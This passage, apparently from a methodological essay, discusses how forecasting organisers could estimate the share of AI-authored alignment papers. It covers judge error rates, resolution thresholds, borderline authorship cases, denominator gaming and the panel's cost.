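The plus-or-minus range is also an approximation known to perform poorly, as *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes. The organisers could instead simulate the uncertainty, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does by redrawing the papers and both error rates 10,000 times. The software judge in that paper had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. With those rates, the 12% in the draft question would become 10.5%.

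### Why a threshold at 10% would be unsafe

A question writer might prefer to ask whether more than 10% of the papers will be AI-authored. The estimate of 11.4% points to Yes, but the range includes 10%.

The corrected estimate is above 10% if the judges find at least 44 AI-authored papers. If the true share is 11.4%, there is about a 25% chance that they find fewer and the question resolves No. If the true share is 9%, there is about a 26% chance that they find 44 or more and it resolves Yes. An excellent forecaster could lose a lot of points because of which papers were sampled.

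A larger sample helps, but the judges would need about 2,800 papers to exclude 10% from the range around 11.4%. If the whole list had only 3,000, about 1,450 would be enough, since they would have read almost half of it. Even then, a small error in the estimate of the judges' accuracy could reverse the answer, and reading more papers for the main sample wouldn't fix it. If the specificity were really 0.96 instead of 0.98, the same observed 12% would mean a true share of 9.3%.

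The criteria could instead specify that the question resolves on the point estimate alone, so 11.4% means Yes whatever the range. This prevents arguments, and forecasters can allow for chance. Someone certain that the true share is 11.4% should put the probability of a Yes at about 75%. But the result would still depend partly on chance whenever the true share is near the threshold.

A numeric question is the best of the three. Forecasters give a range of percentages and score well if the answer falls where they put most of their probability. The difference between 9.3% and 11.4% then lowers their score only slightly instead of reversing the outcome. A site that allows only yes-or-no questions could offer several thresholds, such as 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and resolve each one using the point estimate.

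### Four borderline papers

The table gives the scores that four invented papers would deserve if the judges knew everything.

| Paper | Question | Design | Execution | Analysis | Writing | Correct answer | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed AI work | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Human idea, AI execution | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | No | No, if there are logs |
| Human work with AI polish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | No | No |
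| One AI run, ten papers | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes, once | Yes, once |

**Undisclosed AI work.** A researcher asks an agent why models hide their mistakes, and the agent designs the study, runs it and interprets the results. The researcher rewrites the draft by hand and discloses only language editing. Pangram scores the paper at 4%. On the form, the researcher claims to have designed the experiments. The judges have no evidence against this, so they class the paper as human work.

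Papers like this one lower the sensitivity, but the test set won't show the drop, because people who hide AI work don't volunteer their logs. Suppose a third of AI-authored papers are hidden and the judges recognise 90% of the rest. The real sensitivity is then 0.60, and an observed share of 12% means a true share of 17.2%, but the organisers would still publish 11.4%.

A researcher suspects that a method for detecting deception in one model will fail on others. An agent chooses the models, runs the tests, interprets the results and writes a draft. The researcher sends 60 messages, and 58 of them amount to "continue". The other two tell the agent to drop an unreliable dataset and add a control experiment. The paper would count without those two messages, but they lower its design score to 2, which disqualifies it. Some forecasters will find this rule too strict, but they can read it before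 they answer.

Contaldi's own paper on arXiv's growth was similar, though it isn't about alignment. Claude Opus 5.5 collected the data, did the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours. Contaldi specified the questions and reviewed the analysis, in about 60 interactions with the model. A judge would need the log to know whether any of those interactions changed the design.

Authors may also describe the AI as a tool. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) uses that word for an agent system that automated parts of the research behind a paper accepted at ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life. People checked the work thoroughly and edited the manuscript. Calling the system a tool makes no difference under the draft question, because the judges would ask who designed the experiments and who interpreted the results.

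**Human work with AI polish.** A researcher does the whole study and writes it up in rough English, then has a chatbot rewrite every paragraph. The detector score is 100%, so the judges ask for dated drafts. Whether or not the author sends them, the paper doesn't count, because clause 7 requires evidence that AI did the research.

Editing is by far the most common use in the ICLR disclosures, so the specificity depends heavily on how the judges class papers like this. If they wrongly classed 5% of human-led papers as AI-authored instead of 2%, they would find about 59 AI-authored papers in the sample instead of 48, even though the true number hadn't changed.

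If an agent tests one way of reducing sycophancy on ten models in one run and posts a separate paper about each model, clause 5 treats the ten papers as one project, and only the earliest can enter the sample.

A real system would be harder to deal with. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that wrote 166 papers on 67 topics within AI after its makers suggested nine starting topics. The system kept its plans, code and results, so judges would have unusually good evidence. But each paper tests its own hypothesis, so clause 5 would count most of them separately. If the list had 3,000 projects, 360 of them AI-authored, another 166 alignment papers from one such system would raise the AI-authored share from 12% to 16.6%. That share arguably should rise, since the system would have tested 166 ideas, but forecasters would partly be predicting whether one company decides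 to run it.

arXiv's own rules would slow this down. The Insider reports that its moderators increasingly see studies that authors have split into several papers. Since October 2026, each person can submit at most two papers a month, so one person would need five months to post ten. A joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it, which means that five co-authors could still post all ten in one month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap, so it may not last through 2027.

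### What stays unsettled, and the judges' hours

Many authors won't answer the form. If the judges class 48 papers as AI-authored and can't tell for another 40, those 40 count as human work under clause 7. Before any correction, the share could be from 12% to 22%, a range wider than the sampling margin. The organisers should publish the number of undecided papers, though readers still won't know who did the research in them.

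The draft also sets no minimum quality, so people could add large numbers of poor papers to the list. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) cites an estimate of $15 per paper for The AI Scientist. At that price, a trader could add 300 AI-authored papers for $4,500 and raise the share from 12% to 20%. Under arXiv's limit, the trader would need at least 13 accounts over the year, and the judges might merge some of the papers into one project. A second question restricted to papers accepted at main conferences would be harder to manipulate but would take longer to resolve.

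A venue can also change the list by changing its policy. The social science preprint server SocArXiv turned away papers about AI models for about three months from November 2025 to relieve its moderators, according to its director (Cohen, 2026). If arXiv did the same in 2027, company reports and forum posts would make up more of the list, and the AI-authored share could rise or fall.

Finally, the judges only see papers that pass the language model's screen. If the screen misses more AI-authored papers because they use unusual vocabulary, the judges can't detect this from the sample. Reading a few hundred rejected abstracts would give a rough idea of how many papers the screen missed.

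All this takes a lot of work. If a judge needs 45 minutes per paper, the hours are:

| Task | Judges' hours |
|---|---|
| Two judges score 400 sampled papers | 600 |
| Two judges score 200 test papers | 300 |
| A third judge decides 60 disagreements | 45 |
| Two judges check the topic of 500 abstracts, at five minutes each | 83 |
| Total | 1,028 |

Each of the three judges would work for about 340 hours, or more than eight full-time weeks. At $100 an hour, the panel would cost about $103,000. The usual limit at Metaculus is about 15 minutes. Full logs can run to thousands of lines, so 45 minutes may not be enough for the papers with the best evidence.

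Volunteers might do some of the scoring for free. Tang and colleagues collected 282 reviews of the FARS papers in about three weeks, but 26 of the 166 papers got none. The draft needs about 1,200 scores, more than four times as many. Each judge also has to apply the same standard throughout.

Language models could reduce the cost. A model would score every paper on the list, and people would score a random subset to correct it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes one such method:

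estimate = people's share in the subset + λ × (model's share in the other papers − model's share in the subset).

The organisers choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose people find that 11% of 150 papers are AI-authored, while the model flags 14% of those 150 and 16% of the rest. With λ at 0.8, the estimate is 11 + 0.8 × (16 − 14) = 12.6%. Scoring 150 papers would take two judges 225 hours instead of 600. If the model were useless, λ would be close to zero and the organisers would have to rely on the 150 papers alone, with a sampling margin of 5 points.
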